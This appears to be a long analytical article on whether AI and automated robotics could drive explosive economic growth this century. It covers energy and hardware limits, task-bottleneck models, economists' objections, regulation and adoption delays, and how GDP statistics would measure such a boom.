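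If humanoid production kept growing at its recent pace, it would reach 500,000 a year within two and a half years. Firms could make at most roughly that many with the present supply of precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movements at a robot's joints. Epoch AI expects this limit to rise as suppliers respond. Binder's model needs about 20 million robots by the fourth year after full automation, so today's production isn't evidence that the boom has begun, but it doesn't make his path look impossible either.

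### Power, chips and building time

Machines that generate energy also take energy to make. A solar panel's energy payback time is how long it takes to generate as much energy as was used to make it. If that time is one year, an economy running on such panels cannot grow at a continuous rate above 100% a year, even if everything else takes no resources to make.

Today's large solar plants take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to build them. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, switching the automated economy from fossil fuels to solar power lowers its maximum growth rate from 1.15 to 0.48 per year, so the doubling time rises from 7 months to 17. Electricity generation becomes the slowest industry to reproduce itself, taking 1.6 years when the rest of its supply chain is included, compared with less than three weeks for steel.

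Binder then designed a solar power system to copy itself as quickly as possible. Today's panels need heavy materials to survive 25 years outdoors, but an economy that doubles every few months could use panels that last only one year. His panels would be thin plastic film, rolled out across the ground and fixed with steel staples. Iron-air batteries would store power for the night. The table gives results for a system that sends its power 1,000 kilometres.

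| What the calculation includes | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Energy to make the panels, cables and batteries | 7 days |
| Energy to build the factories that make them | 13 days |
| Time to process materials and build the factories | 16 days |

Across his four designs, the shortest doubling time stayed between about ten days and a month, even with a delay of up to twelve days at every step in the supply chain. Much of this is untested. Manufacturers have not deployed the panels' light-absorbing material at scale in the form he needs. Researchers have shown that the battery's catalyst works for hundreds of hours, but the design needs it to last a year. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, also did much of the design work and estimated the size of the factories.

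More importantly, the calculation considers only the limit set by energy. Binder thought that robots, vehicles and computer chips might well take longer to reproduce, because they need longer supply chains and more complicated factories. Even with free energy, the fastest growth rate in his model of the present economy rises only from 1.15 to 1.5, so doubling in weeks would require new ways of making almost everything.

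Chips are the clearest example. A reader of *The AI industrial explosion part 1* objected that chip factories are so complex and slow to build that extra spending might not expand them fast enough. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the capital a fast-growing economy needs, so the economy could make up for the delay by starting more factories earlier. That answer works for a steady expansion that investors can plan, but it is weaker at the beginning, when a shortage of a few specialised machines could hold up production however much money is available.

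The amount of computing needed is also very uncertain. In Binder's central estimate, one eight-chip server can do the work of more than a hundred people, but this depends on the brain's computing power, for which plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000. He accepted that costs 1,000 times higher could slow growth considerably, although he expected them to fall.

Most factories take one or two years to build, but Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. The faster the rest of the economy grows, the more growth is lost during construction. At a continuous growth rate of 0.8 per year, capital that sits idle for two years could otherwise have grown fivefold. Binder halves the construction time in his calculation because builders use materials gradually instead of buying them all on the first day. Even so, a doubling time of a few months would require much faster construction than the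 best current projects achieve.

### What fruit flies can show

Living things copy themselves much faster than factories do. Some bacteria double in hours, but Davidson and Hadshar thought bacteria might be too simple to build complicated machines, so they looked at animals with brains. A fruit fly becomes an adult in about seven days, and a female can then lay up to 100 eggs a day. In good conditions, two flies could become 202 adults in eight days, which means doubling every 1.2 days. Rats can double in about six weeks, and an economy that doubled every six weeks would grow roughly 400-fold in a year.

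The comparison shows that physics allows complex objects to copy themselves within days. It is much weaker evidence about an economy, partly because flies eat food in which other organisms have already captured the energy and built most of the molecules a fly needs. The flies' doubling time leaves out that work. A robot economy would have to produce its materials from rock, air and sunlight. Some algae live on sunlight and double every couple of hours, but Binder points out that they cannot generate electricity, maintain a large, stable structure or send energy over long distances.

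A fly also makes only more flies, whereas an economy has to make turbines, chips, lorries and the machines that produce them. A commenter on another forum copy of *The industrial explosion* suggested growing large amounts of insect-like tissue and merging it into bigger biological robots, which could then build ordinary factories. This would speed up robot production, but on Binder's figures a mechanical robot already pays for itself in six weeks, and the ordinary factories take longer.

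### Energy and the size of the economy

Fast growth could use up the available energy within years. The world uses about 20 terawatts (TW), or 20 trillion watts. The Earth's surface and air absorb about 120,000 TW of sunlight, 6,000 times as much, so energy use could double about 12.6 times before matching it. Capturing all of that sunlight would leave none for plants or anything else. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* estimates that covering all land with solar panels would deliver about 6,000 TW, 300 times present use.

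The next table shows how long growth could last if each unit of output always needed the same amount of energy.

| Energy limit | Doublings left | At 3% growth | At 30% growth | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels on all land | 8.2 | 193 years | 22 years | 8.2 years |
| All absorbed sunlight | 12.6 | 294 years | 33 years | 12.6 years |

The second limit is twenty times as high as the first, but it would add less than five years to a boom in which output doubled every year. Greater efficiency would also extend the boom only slightly if growth still meant making more physical goods. The best iron and aluminium plants already use about twice the theoretical minimum energy, so reaching the minimum would allow one more doubling. Software and services might grow for longer because their value can rise without a matching increase in energy use.

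*On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) concludes that such limits rule out explosive growth. It argues that efficiency gains would lead people to use more energy in total, and that faster product cycles would use more materials. Both could be true without preventing a boom from starting. The limits do rule out lasting explosive growth on Earth, but an economy with eight doublings left has room for two decades of 30% annual growth.

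We can infer much less about the peak rate from them. Suppose automated production starts at today's size and doubles in the first year, and technology improves as production expands. Davidson and Hadshar's range implies that the growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings of output. The table shows each case until solar panels cover all land.

| Doublings of output needed to double the growth rate | Length of the boom | Growth in its final year |
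|---|---|---|
| Growth never accelerates | 8.2 years | 100% |
| Five | 4.9 years | 500% |
| Three | 3.7 years | 1,550% |
| One | 1.4 years | 21,000% |

All four booms end with an economy of the same size. The longest boom lasts six times as long as the shortest, but the highest peak growth rate is about 200 times the lowest. A real economy would slow down before using the last piece of land, which would lower all four peaks, most of all in the fastest booms.

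The energy limit makes the most extreme forecasts harder to believe. Growth of 10,000%, the top of the Metaculus scale, multiplies output by 101. If the economy can become only 300 times as large as it is now, such a year would have to begin before the economy had tripled. Unless output stopped depending on energy, factories would have to go almost immediately from ordinary growth to doubling about every eight weeks. If the limit were instead all absorbed sunlight, the economy could grow almost sixtyfold before that year began.

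Davidson and Hadshar's own calculation allows much more acceleration. They assumed that robots could use 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth and that each would need 100 watts, about as much as a human body. That would support 100 trillion humanoid robots, a billion times as many as firms have ever made. If costs kept falling with experience throughout that expansion, the number of robots would eventually double in a few days on their cautious assumptions and in a few hours on their central ones.

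However, robots are starting from almost nothing, whereas the world already has many power stations, mines and factories. Using 5% of sunlight would provide about 500 times as much energy as the world uses today, which is nine doublings. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings of energy use, a doubling time of one year would fall to about six weeks, not to hours. Davidson and Hadshar mention that other kinds of capital could slow the growth of robots in this way, but they leave this out of their calculation.

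Waste heat would be a tighter limit for nuclear power, fossil fuels or fusion, which add heat that would not otherwise reach the surface. Using 1,200 TW from these sources, about six doublings of today's energy use, would add 1% to the heat the Earth absorbs from the sun. Before any feedbacks, the planet would have to warm by about 0.6°C to radiate the extra heat away. At 12,000 TW, the warming would be about 6°C. Solar power adds less heat because most of the sunlight would have become heat anyway. It still adds some, since dark panels absorb light that pale ground would reflect.

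Mineral shortages would probably force design changes before they stopped growth. Binder estimates that building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil. For an economy ten times as large, miners would have to work copper ores so poor that his cost estimates probably stop being reliable, but aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. His solar design would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 TW, but seawater contains more iodine, and other panels could do without caesium.

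Expansion into space would eventually remove these limits. The Sun emits about three billion times as much power as the Earth absorbs, enough for more than thirty further doublings. But a boom that doubled output every year would run out of land in just over eight years, so the economy would need a large space industry by then to avoid slowing down.

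## What could keep growth in single digits

Even if factories could copy themselves within a year or two, growth could stay low if firms were slow to use AI, if some essential work still needed people, or if governments or investors held back. Moll and Imas (2026) make this case in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, although they expect AI to become extremely capable. Moll is one of the economists who bet against 15% US growth by 2033. Imas is the director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, according to Patel's interview with him.

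They consider growth above 10% a year in advanced economies extremely unlikely over the next 10 to 15 years, and call 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline. If the whole world grew by 5% a year until 2041, 2021 would still be the century's fastest year so far. They describe the uncertainty as enormous. They don't argue about 2080 or 2100, and a peak of 50% in 2070 would not contradict their claims.

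Moll and Imas recommend first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate that implies. Becoming twice as rich takes growth of only 4.7% a year, while becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6%. Growth would also take time to pick up. If it stayed at 2% for the first five years, doubling output by the fifteenth would require 6.1% a year for the other ten.

They accept that nothing in standard growth theory keeps growth in single digits. Their objection is that double-digit growth would need five conditions to hold together:

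- Firms automate work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, instead of on things that still need human work or scarce materials.
- Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

The last condition is stricter than necessary, since growth reaches double digits in the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues with almost no contribution from research. The first two conditions matter more because together they determine how much the remaining human work limits output.

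### How far a bottleneck limits output

Suppose output *Y* depends on many equally important tasks, and that each initially produces one unit. Economists often combine them with the formula

*Y* = (average of *y*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ*−1)),

where *y* is the output of each task and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If *σ* is below 1, the exponent on *y* is negative, so a task's term falls to zero as its output becomes unlimited. If machines make a share *s* of the tasks free, only the remaining 1 − *s* count, and output rises at most to

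(1 − *s*)^(−*σ*/(1−*σ*))

times its original level. With *σ* at 0.5, automating half of the tasks doubles output and automating 90% raises it tenfold.

This ceiling assumes that the people and equipment freed by automation stand idle. If they all move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − *s*) times as much input, and the ceiling rises to (1 − *s*)^(−1/(1−*σ*)). Erdil and Besiroglu use this version. The table shows both ceilings with *σ* at 0.5, and the growth rates assume that the whole gain takes ten years.

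| Share of tasks automated | Output if freed workers and equipment stand idle | Annual growth | Output if they move to other tasks | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 7% | 4 times | 15% |
| 90% | 10 times | 26% | 100 times | 58% |
| 99% | 100 times | 58% | 10,000 times | 151% |

A bottleneck therefore limits how large the economy can become, but growth can still be explosive before the economy reaches that limit. The limit depends heavily on *σ*. With 90% of tasks automated and no movement between tasks, output rises only 3.2-fold if *σ* is one third, but 100-fold if it is two thirds.

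Nobody has good measurements of *σ*, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity between capital and labour in the United States, but *σ* could be lower. Firms automate more tasks when machines get cheaper, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute than the tasks themselves.

The share of tasks that firms automate could also stay well below the share that AI can do. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) assumes that AI could do 60% of tasks, but that checking its work, legal liability and the cost of fitting it into a business reduce the usable share to 48%. With *σ* at 0.5, the ceiling is between 1.9 and 3.7 times present output. Reaching it over twenty years would add between 3% and 7% a year.

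Counting whole industries instead of tasks gives a much smaller effect. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an opinion article, argues that doubling productivity in manufacturing, law and banking would raise total output by only 20%, because they make up about 20% of the US and British economies. With *σ* at 0.5, the gain would be only 11% to 13%. But these estimates leave out work that AI could do in other industries. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* explains that Anthropic's scenarios count separate tasks within each job, including a nurse's paperwork.

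### Why the last tasks matter most

The next table shows growth if firms automate one percentage point of all tasks each year, again with *σ* at 0.5.

| Tasks already automated | Growth if freed workers and equipment stand idle | Growth if they move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| 80% | 5.3% | 11% |
| 90% | 11% | 23% |
| 95% | 25% | 56% |

Growth stays in single digits for about eighty years in both cases, then rises quickly as each newly automated task removes a larger share of the remaining limits on output. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same pattern to argue that slow automation would delay explosive growth but not prevent it.

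Their argument assumes that automation doesn't slow down when only the hardest tasks are left. If firms automate a constant 2% of the *remaining* tasks each year, growth stays at 4.1% when freed workers and equipment can move. At 5% a year, it stays at 11%. Growth never accelerates, even though machines eventually do almost every task.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to measure these forces in US data. They found that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most productivity growth came from giving more tasks to these faster-improving machines. If businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, their productivity would have grown 87% less between then and 2023.

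Jones and Tonetti's measurement is rough because they had to ask ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when. They then simulated the future in a model where automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth accelerates for at least fifty years but reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060.

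Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth in the fast scenario reaches 13% by 2040. Moll and Imas consider such growth extremely unlikely in that period, so accepting the weak-link model doesn't establish that they are right. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by 2040 because he thinks automation will happen sooner. However, Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites figures from the same paper in which output is only 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion may not be detectable until after 2100.

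Other models also differ on whether bottlenecks last. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an economy that eventually becomes fully automated even though its tasks are poor substitutes for one another. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation is fast enough. But *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers a case in which machines can never do some essential physical tasks at any finite cost, so human labour stays necessary even with unlimited computing power.

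Evidence about robots could help decide between these models, because physical work is the most plausible long-lasting bottleneck. Better software alone is weak evidence about how soon that work could be automated. Nobody has shown that any essential physical task is impossible to automate, but automating the last few could still take decades.

### Benjamin Jones's review of Davidson

The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones who wrote with Tonetti) reviewed Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy before publication. He praised its clarity but considered 30% growth very unlikely.

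Jones first objected to the historical comparison. Davidson had argued that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, and could do so again. But if early growth was 0.03%, it rose a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. Jones thought history shows only that growth can rise by about three percentage points.

Davidson agreed that this weakened his argument. He replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss 3% growth. He also suggested counting only growth rates that lasted several doublings of output, which would rule out arbitrarily low starting points. His reply shows that an unprecedented rate isn't impossible, but provides little evidence that it is likely.

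Jones also estimated that if income per head grew by 30% a year for 25 years, people would become roughly 1,000 times as rich. Americans today are about 100 times as rich as people living at the edge of starvation, so those 25 years would have to multiply incomes by ten times as much as all of history has. In Jones's scenario, airports, factories and skills would become obsolete within a few years, and their owners would resist the change.

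Davidson answered that large gains need not require strange new technology. Average world income was about $10,000 a year, but some people already consumed more than $1 million a year. If AI gave everyone that standard of living over 18 years, income per head would grow by about 30% a year. However, rich people spend much of their money on land in desirable places and on other people's time, so the example works only if machines can replace those people and copies of those places are good enough.

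Jones's main objection was that bottlenecks could hold back growth. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine. Such gains made food so cheap that agriculture shrank from about half of US output to a couple of per cent, and further improvements in farming now hardly affect total output. Computing power per dollar has grown by more than 30% a year without speeding up overall economic growth.

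He also doubted that more machines would always produce more of what people want. Self-driving cars could replace drivers, but ten times as many of them would not make commutes ten times as fast, and might cause traffic jams. Faster travel would require new inventions, and AI might then have to wait for slow experiments to test its ideas.

Davidson thought that expert advice, therapy, teaching and medical care are scarce enough that their output could rise a great deal before more of them became nearly worthless. In an interview for Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, Jones accepted that robots with human-level physical and mental abilities could bring "really rapid growth". The remaining disagreement is largely about whether such robots will exist and how soon they could do nearly everything.

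### Acemoglu's estimate and later ones

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by only 0.66% over ten years. He multiplied four numbers: the share of tasks that AI could affect, the share of those that would be profitable to automate, the average saving, and labour's share of costs. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares his four numbers with those in two later papers.

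| | Acemoglu (2024) | Aghion and Bunel (2024) | Korinek and colleagues (2026), extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| Share of these that use AI | 23% | 50% | 60% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 55% |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% |
| Productivity gain | 0.66% in ten years | 6.8% in ten years | 13.4% in six years |

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula as Acemoglu and got a result ten times as large. None of their inputs was more than about three times his, but the differences multiply.

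Acemoglu's estimate is weak evidence about machines that can replace most workers. Even if AI did every task at no cost, his formula with a labour share of 60% would give a gain of only 60%, or 4.8% a year over ten years. The formula is an approximation for modest changes, and it leaves out the self-reinforcing investment that could cause explosive growth.

Recent data are consistent with his pessimism about the near term. The Adam Smith Institute's *We don't believe the productivity numbers about AI* quotes Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, who sees the AI boom in investment and share prices but not yet in productivity statistics. The institute suspects that the statistics miss part of the benefit.

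### How long adoption could take

Firms often need decades to reorganise around a new technology. Electricity began to spread in the 1890s, overtook steam around 1920 and finished replacing it in the 1940s, according to AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely, explosive growth is science fiction*. Computers followed a similar pattern, and the economist Robert Solow remarked that they were in wide use but had no visible effect on the productivity statistics.

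A delay of this length could lower growth a lot. If AI eventually made the economy 100 times as large, spreading the gain evenly over fifty years would mean growth of 9.6% a year, compared with 58% a year over ten years. But adoption is rarely even. If the economy grew tenfold in the fastest ten of those fifty years and tenfold again over the other forty, growth in the fastest decade would average 26% a year.

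AI might also spread unevenly across kinds of work. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that AI has improved fastest at mathematics and coding, partly because results there are easy to check, and that these gains may not carry over to most jobs. He would expect programmers' total wages to rise if AI made them much more productive, but says they have not noticeably risen.

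Those who expect an explosion reply that AI, unlike electric motors, can help firms adopt it. For example, AI could direct manual workers, so firms could start to benefit before they had rebuilt their factories. Erdil and Besiroglu think the transition from AI's first noticeable effect on the economy to full automation could plausibly take 30 to 40 years at most. They also point out that a 10,000-fold increase in output over eighty years would not be explosive. It would still mean growth of 12% a year, so a delay long enough to prevent an explosion might not keep growth in single digits.

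### Research may still need experiments

Automated research could itself be held back by a shortage of computing power. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a Google DeepMind researcher who guessed that ten times as much computing power would make work on the company's Gemini models about five times as fast. If that relationship held generally, and doubling both researchers and computing power doubled the pace of research, 1,000 times as many AI researchers sharing the same computers would make research only about eight times as fast.

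This is a single offhand guess, and researchers might design experiments that need less computing power. In chemistry or medicine, laboratories and clinical trials could be harder to speed up. But slow research would mainly keep a boom from accelerating, not prevent the boom itself.

### Regulation and political resistance

Erdil and Besiroglu write that governments could slow AI down by restricting large training runs, using copyright law to limit training data, or requiring human supervision in places such as courtrooms and hospitals. A supervision requirement would create a bottleneck even if machines could do the work well. Workers and firms that stood to lose from automation would have good reason to ask for such rules.

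They counter that the economic and military advantages of AI would make worldwide restrictions hard to maintain, especially as training becomes cheaper. They compare AI to nuclear weapons, whose spread governments have slowed but not stopped. They also cite England's attempts from the 1780s to the 1840s to keep industrial machinery and skilled workers from leaving the country, which smugglers largely defeated.

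The English example shows that it is hard to keep technology from countries that want it. It is weaker evidence about whether voters will restrict technology in their own country. But a few countries without such restrictions could be enough to push world growth into double digits. If countries with 10% of world output grow by 30% a year while strict rules hold everyone else to 3%, world growth is only 5.7% in the first year. After ten years, the fast-growing countries produce more than half of world output, and world growth is 17%.

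That calculation assumes that those countries can get enough machines, energy and materials, and that their rivals don't stop them. Restrictions could therefore keep the century's peak growth rate in single digits if they covered almost every large economy and lasted until 2100. Restrictions in only a few countries would probably move the boom elsewhere.

### Demand for human work

People might prefer to buy some things from other people even if machines provided them equally well. Many customers pay for a barista although a machine can make excellent coffee, and few parents would leave a small child with a robot. In Understanding AI, Korinek says that anything only humans could provide would become relatively more expensive, as services have in the past.

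Total growth is roughly the average growth of different kinds of output, weighted by how much people spend on each. If machine-made output grows by 30% a year and human services don't grow at all, total growth stays below 10% only if people spend more than two-thirds of their money on human services. If machine-made output doubled every year, that share would have to be over 90%.

Spending could eventually shift that far, but perhaps only after several years of very fast growth. People have become many times richer since the Middle Ages and still spend only a small part of their income on live performers, because inventors kept creating new things to buy. A preference for human work can also be compatible with growth if the rest of the economy doesn't depend on that work. For example, employing people in cafés doesn't limit how many power stations robots can build.

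People might also work less as they get richer. In the same article, Basil Halperin expects this in a world where everything is cheap. Working less would reduce output today, but hardly at all once machines did nearly all the work.

### Buyers and investors

Automation could leave many people without wages, and firms might then struggle to sell what their machines produce. But every sale creates income for someone, such as the machines' owners, and governments could tax and redistribute part of it. Firms can also sell machines to each other, and the automated economy Binder describes grows fastest with no consumers.

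Still, investors need to believe the new equipment will eventually pay off. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech's Spending?* (2026) warns that productivity may need to nearly triple to justify about $1 trillion of AI investment. The Korea Times article predicts that the boom will end in a market crash that reduces retirement savings and consumer confidence.

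Planned investment in AI is small compared with what explosive growth would require. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) cites an estimate that data centres may need $6.7 trillion of investment by 2030. Over five years, that would be a little more than 1% of world output a year, whereas the planner in the GATE model would have invested about 24% of world output in 2025 alone. *AI Can Lift Global Growth* also warns that energy shortages could delay the spread of AI.

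Those who expect explosive growth can reply that investment will follow profits, so an automated factory that pays for itself in a year would attract plenty of money. That argument is persuasive once such factories exist. Before then, a crash could set investment back by years, particularly if it bankrupted the firms closest to building them, though a crash in the 2020s would not rule out explosive growth in the 2070s.

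### Cyberattacks, war and catastrophe

Because of bottlenecks, AI could cause large losses before it brings large gains. Charles Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth can accelerate only after almost all of the economy's weak links are automated, whereas an attacker needs to damage only one. Someone could use AI that writes excellent software to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before AI can run a factory.

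Repeated attacks would have to be extremely destructive to keep an automated economy's growth in single digits. Destroying an extra 5% of all machines each year would lower growth by about five percentage points, so bringing 30% growth below 10% would require destroying more than an extra 20% each year. Defenders would have AI too, although they might adopt it too late.

War could delay a boom by destroying chip factories or cutting off trade, but it could also speed one up if governments spent heavily on robots and weapons. Only a catastrophe that came before the boom and from which civilisation never recovered would be certain to lower the century's peak. Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* reports that a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas chart includes this possibility as a path on which US output per head falls to zero. People who expect explosive growth have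 no general reply to this objection, since the same advanced AI could cause either the boom or the catastrophe.

### How much a delay matters by 2100

Many of these obstacles could either postpone the fastest year or make it slower, depending on how long they last.

| Obstacle | Mainly delays the peak if | Lowers the peak before 2100 if |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that machines cannot do | Firms automate the last ones within decades | Essential tasks stay human, or automation is very gradual |
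| Slow adoption | Firms start late but then change quickly | The gains spread evenly over half a century or more |
| Regulation | A few sizeable countries allow automation | Nearly all large economies restrict it until 2100 |
| Demand for human work | Spending shifts only after the boom starts | People soon spend most of their income on human services |
| Weak investment | A crash interrupts the boom | Investors never fund enough machines |
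| War or catastrophe | Industry recovers | Civilisation does not recover |

If explosive growth always took twenty years to follow AGI, the chance of it happening this century would be only about a fifth lower than if it followed immediately. AGI would have to arrive by 2080 instead of 2100. The expert panel put the chance of AGI at roughly 40% by 2050 and 80% by 2100, which suggests about 64% by 2080. The proportional reduction is the same whatever the chance that AGI causes explosive growth.

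The same delay would rule out AI-driven explosive growth before 2041, because AGI would have had to arrive by 2021. A fifty-year delay, about as long as electricity's, would halve the chance of such growth this century.

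## Whether measured GDP would register the peak

Forecasting questions and bets about growth are settled using official statistics, which could miss explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of that at 10–33%. Statistics could also show explosive growth in a year when daily life changed little. Both problems come from how statisticians combine millions of different products into one number.

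### How chained growth works

Real GDP growth is roughly a weighted average,

*g* = *w*₁*g*₁ + *w*₂*g*₂ + …,

where each *g* on the right is the growth in the quantity of one final good or service, and each *w* is its share of total spending. Statisticians update the shares every year and multiply the yearly results together, which is called chaining.

Suppose one sector's output doubles every year while the rest of the economy doesn't grow. If the sector receives half of all spending, it adds 50 percentage points to GDP growth. If its prices then fall so far that it receives only 5% of spending, it adds 5 points, even though its output is still doubling.

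Measured growth would be much higher if everything were valued at old prices. If the sector's share fell from a half to a twentieth over six years, its output would be 64 times as large at the end of them. At the first year's prices, the sector would then make up 64 of every 65 dollars of output, so measured growth in the following year would be 98% instead of 5%.

US statisticians used fixed prices until the late 1990s. Charles Jones's *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* (2002) showed that the US economy grew by 6.6% in 1998 at 1992 prices, but by just under 4% with chaining. The gap came from products such as computers, which were getting cheaper while their output grew quickly. Jones preferred chaining because, under fixed prices, slow-growing goods eventually have almost no effect on the growth rate, even if people still spend half their income on them.

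When quantities change a lot within a year, the exact formula also affects measured growth. European Union countries value both years' output at the earlier year's prices. The United States and Canada also calculate growth at the later year's prices, then take the geometric mean of the two results. If a sector with 35% of spending doubles its output and halves its prices, and nothing else changes, growth is 35% by the European method, which counts as explosive, but 28% by the North American one, which doesn't.

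### Better products

Statisticians also have to judge how much better this year's products are than last year's. One method is hedonic adjustment, which treats a computer or a car as a bundle of characteristics and compares prices with those characteristics held constant (Conversable Economist, *Is GDP failing to capture AI*, 2026). Any error in the price index becomes an error in measured output, as *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) notes for information technology.

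The possible error is very large for AI. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) compared models with similar benchmark scores and estimated that the price of a given quality of AI output falls by 94% a year. Statistical agencies regard quality-adjusted declines of 20–30% as exceptional.

The table shows how this could affect world growth. In the example, final buyers spend 1% of their money on AI at the start of the year, their AI spending rises by 145%, and nothing else changes.

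| Recorded fall in AI prices | Growth of AI output | World growth at start-of-year prices | World growth by the American formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 250% | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| 94% | About 4,000% | 40% | 20% |

A sector with 1% of spending could therefore produce a year of explosive measured growth. That is unlikely, partly because a model that does much better on a benchmark may be only slightly more useful. Firms also buy much of today's AI as an input, and a better input raises GDP only if it improves what they sell.

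Korinek and McKelvey estimated that real output of the US AI economy grew by about 2,600% a year in 2024 and 2025. If all the quality improvement had passed into final products, it would have added two percentage points to US growth in 2024 and four in 2025. They call this an upper bound and don't claim that the official figures are far wrong today. Earlier researchers found that statistics had missed some of the internet's value, but too little to explain the productivity slowdown. Korinek and McKelvey think AI could eventually cause larger measurement errors because it may replace workers instead of just helping them.

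### New products that lower growth

*GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) describes a problem that perfect price data would not solve. In the paper's example, an economy produces only food, and food production grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents string quartets, whose number grows by 1% a year. People have as much food as before, plus music, but measured growth falls below 5%. It approaches 1% as they get enough to eat and spend a growing share of their money on music.

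If the quartets later disappeared, GDP would fall further. The economy would then produce the same food as one that had never had quartets, but its real GDP would be lower. Chained GDP therefore depends on the order of events as well as on where the economy starts and ends, unless everyone has the same unchanging tastes and divides their budget in the same way whether rich or poor.

Trammell also built a model in which people eventually get an unlimited quantity of every product for free, yet GDP growth never changes. Books are a rough example, since anyone can now make endless digital copies of *The Canterbury Tales*, but readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. He suspects that something similar helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady.

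GDP can also exaggerate progress. In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell imagined an economy whose only product is horses. Its GDP can rise without limit as the horses multiply, but no number of horses would give people everything a middle-class American has today.

These examples show only that a technological explosion with modest GDP growth is possible, not that it is likely. For GDP growth to stay modest, new products would have to keep arriving and take most of people's spending while their production grew slowly. But machines that can make anything should also be able to expand new industries quickly. Trammell himself considers growth millions of times faster than today's to be a natural central case if machines do everything.

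His uncertainty is wide, however. Given full automation, the middle half of his distribution for peak growth runs from ten times today's rate to a trillion times. He also gives about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or human company, permanently limits GDP before growth has risen tenfold. Together, these estimates put his median at about ten times today's rate, or roughly 30% a year for the world economy. He counts only rates that last until the economy has grown at least tenfold, and he doesn't limit the forecast to this century.

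Free services create a simpler problem. A free chatbot has no price, so GDP gives it no weight as a consumer service, however much people use it. The GDP-B project tries to fill this gap by asking people how much money they would accept to give up such products. Trammell thinks perfect surveys of this kind would capture the value of new goods, but GDP would still depend on the order of events.

Forecasters should therefore lower their probabilities somewhat if they expect measured GDP to understate an explosion. Someone who gives a physical explosion a 40% chance, and thinks GDP would record 30% growth in 60% of those cases, should answer 24%. The August 2026 Metaculus forecast implies about the same probability, but it doesn't separate doubt about the explosion from doubt about the statistics.

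### Robots that build robots

GDP would probably register a boom in robot production, because new machines count as investment, which is part of final output. AI investment has already shown up quickly in GDP. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up only 4% of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth (Fortune, 2025). He added that without the AI boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have produced about half as much growth elsewhere in the economy as the boom did.

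As prices fall, robots are more likely than consumer goods to keep their share of spending. Once people have enough food, they spend a smaller share of their income on it, but the owners of an automated factory may keep reinvesting half of their income however cheap robots become. If half of all spending goes to robots and robot production doubles every year, robots add 50 percentage points to annual GDP growth measured at start-of-year prices.

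The exception is if owners use their savings to buy existing land. That would raise land prices but add nothing to GDP, because nobody has produced anything new.

Measured world GDP would therefore probably show a robot boom within a year or two of its start. Forecasters who expect self-expanding factories should lower their forecasts less to allow for growth that GDP misses than those who expect a surge in software and entertainment.

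### An AI economy that trades little with people

Korinek and McKelvey imagine all AI activity on an island that imports electricity and human labour from the rest of the economy. The island's GDP is its final output minus those imports. They use the island to measure today's AI sector, but a future AI economy could be almost as isolated, one in which machines mostly build more machines and people buy very little of the output.

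National accounts would still include that AI economy if it operated inside a country and reported its output, since machines that a firm builds for its own use count as investment. If the AI economy made up half of output and doubled in a year while the rest grew by 2%, GDP would grow by 51%. Measured by GDP, this growth would be explosive even if most people noticed little improvement in their own lives. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* uses the term "Ghost GDP" for a similar gap, between output growth and growth in the income that people spend on consumption.

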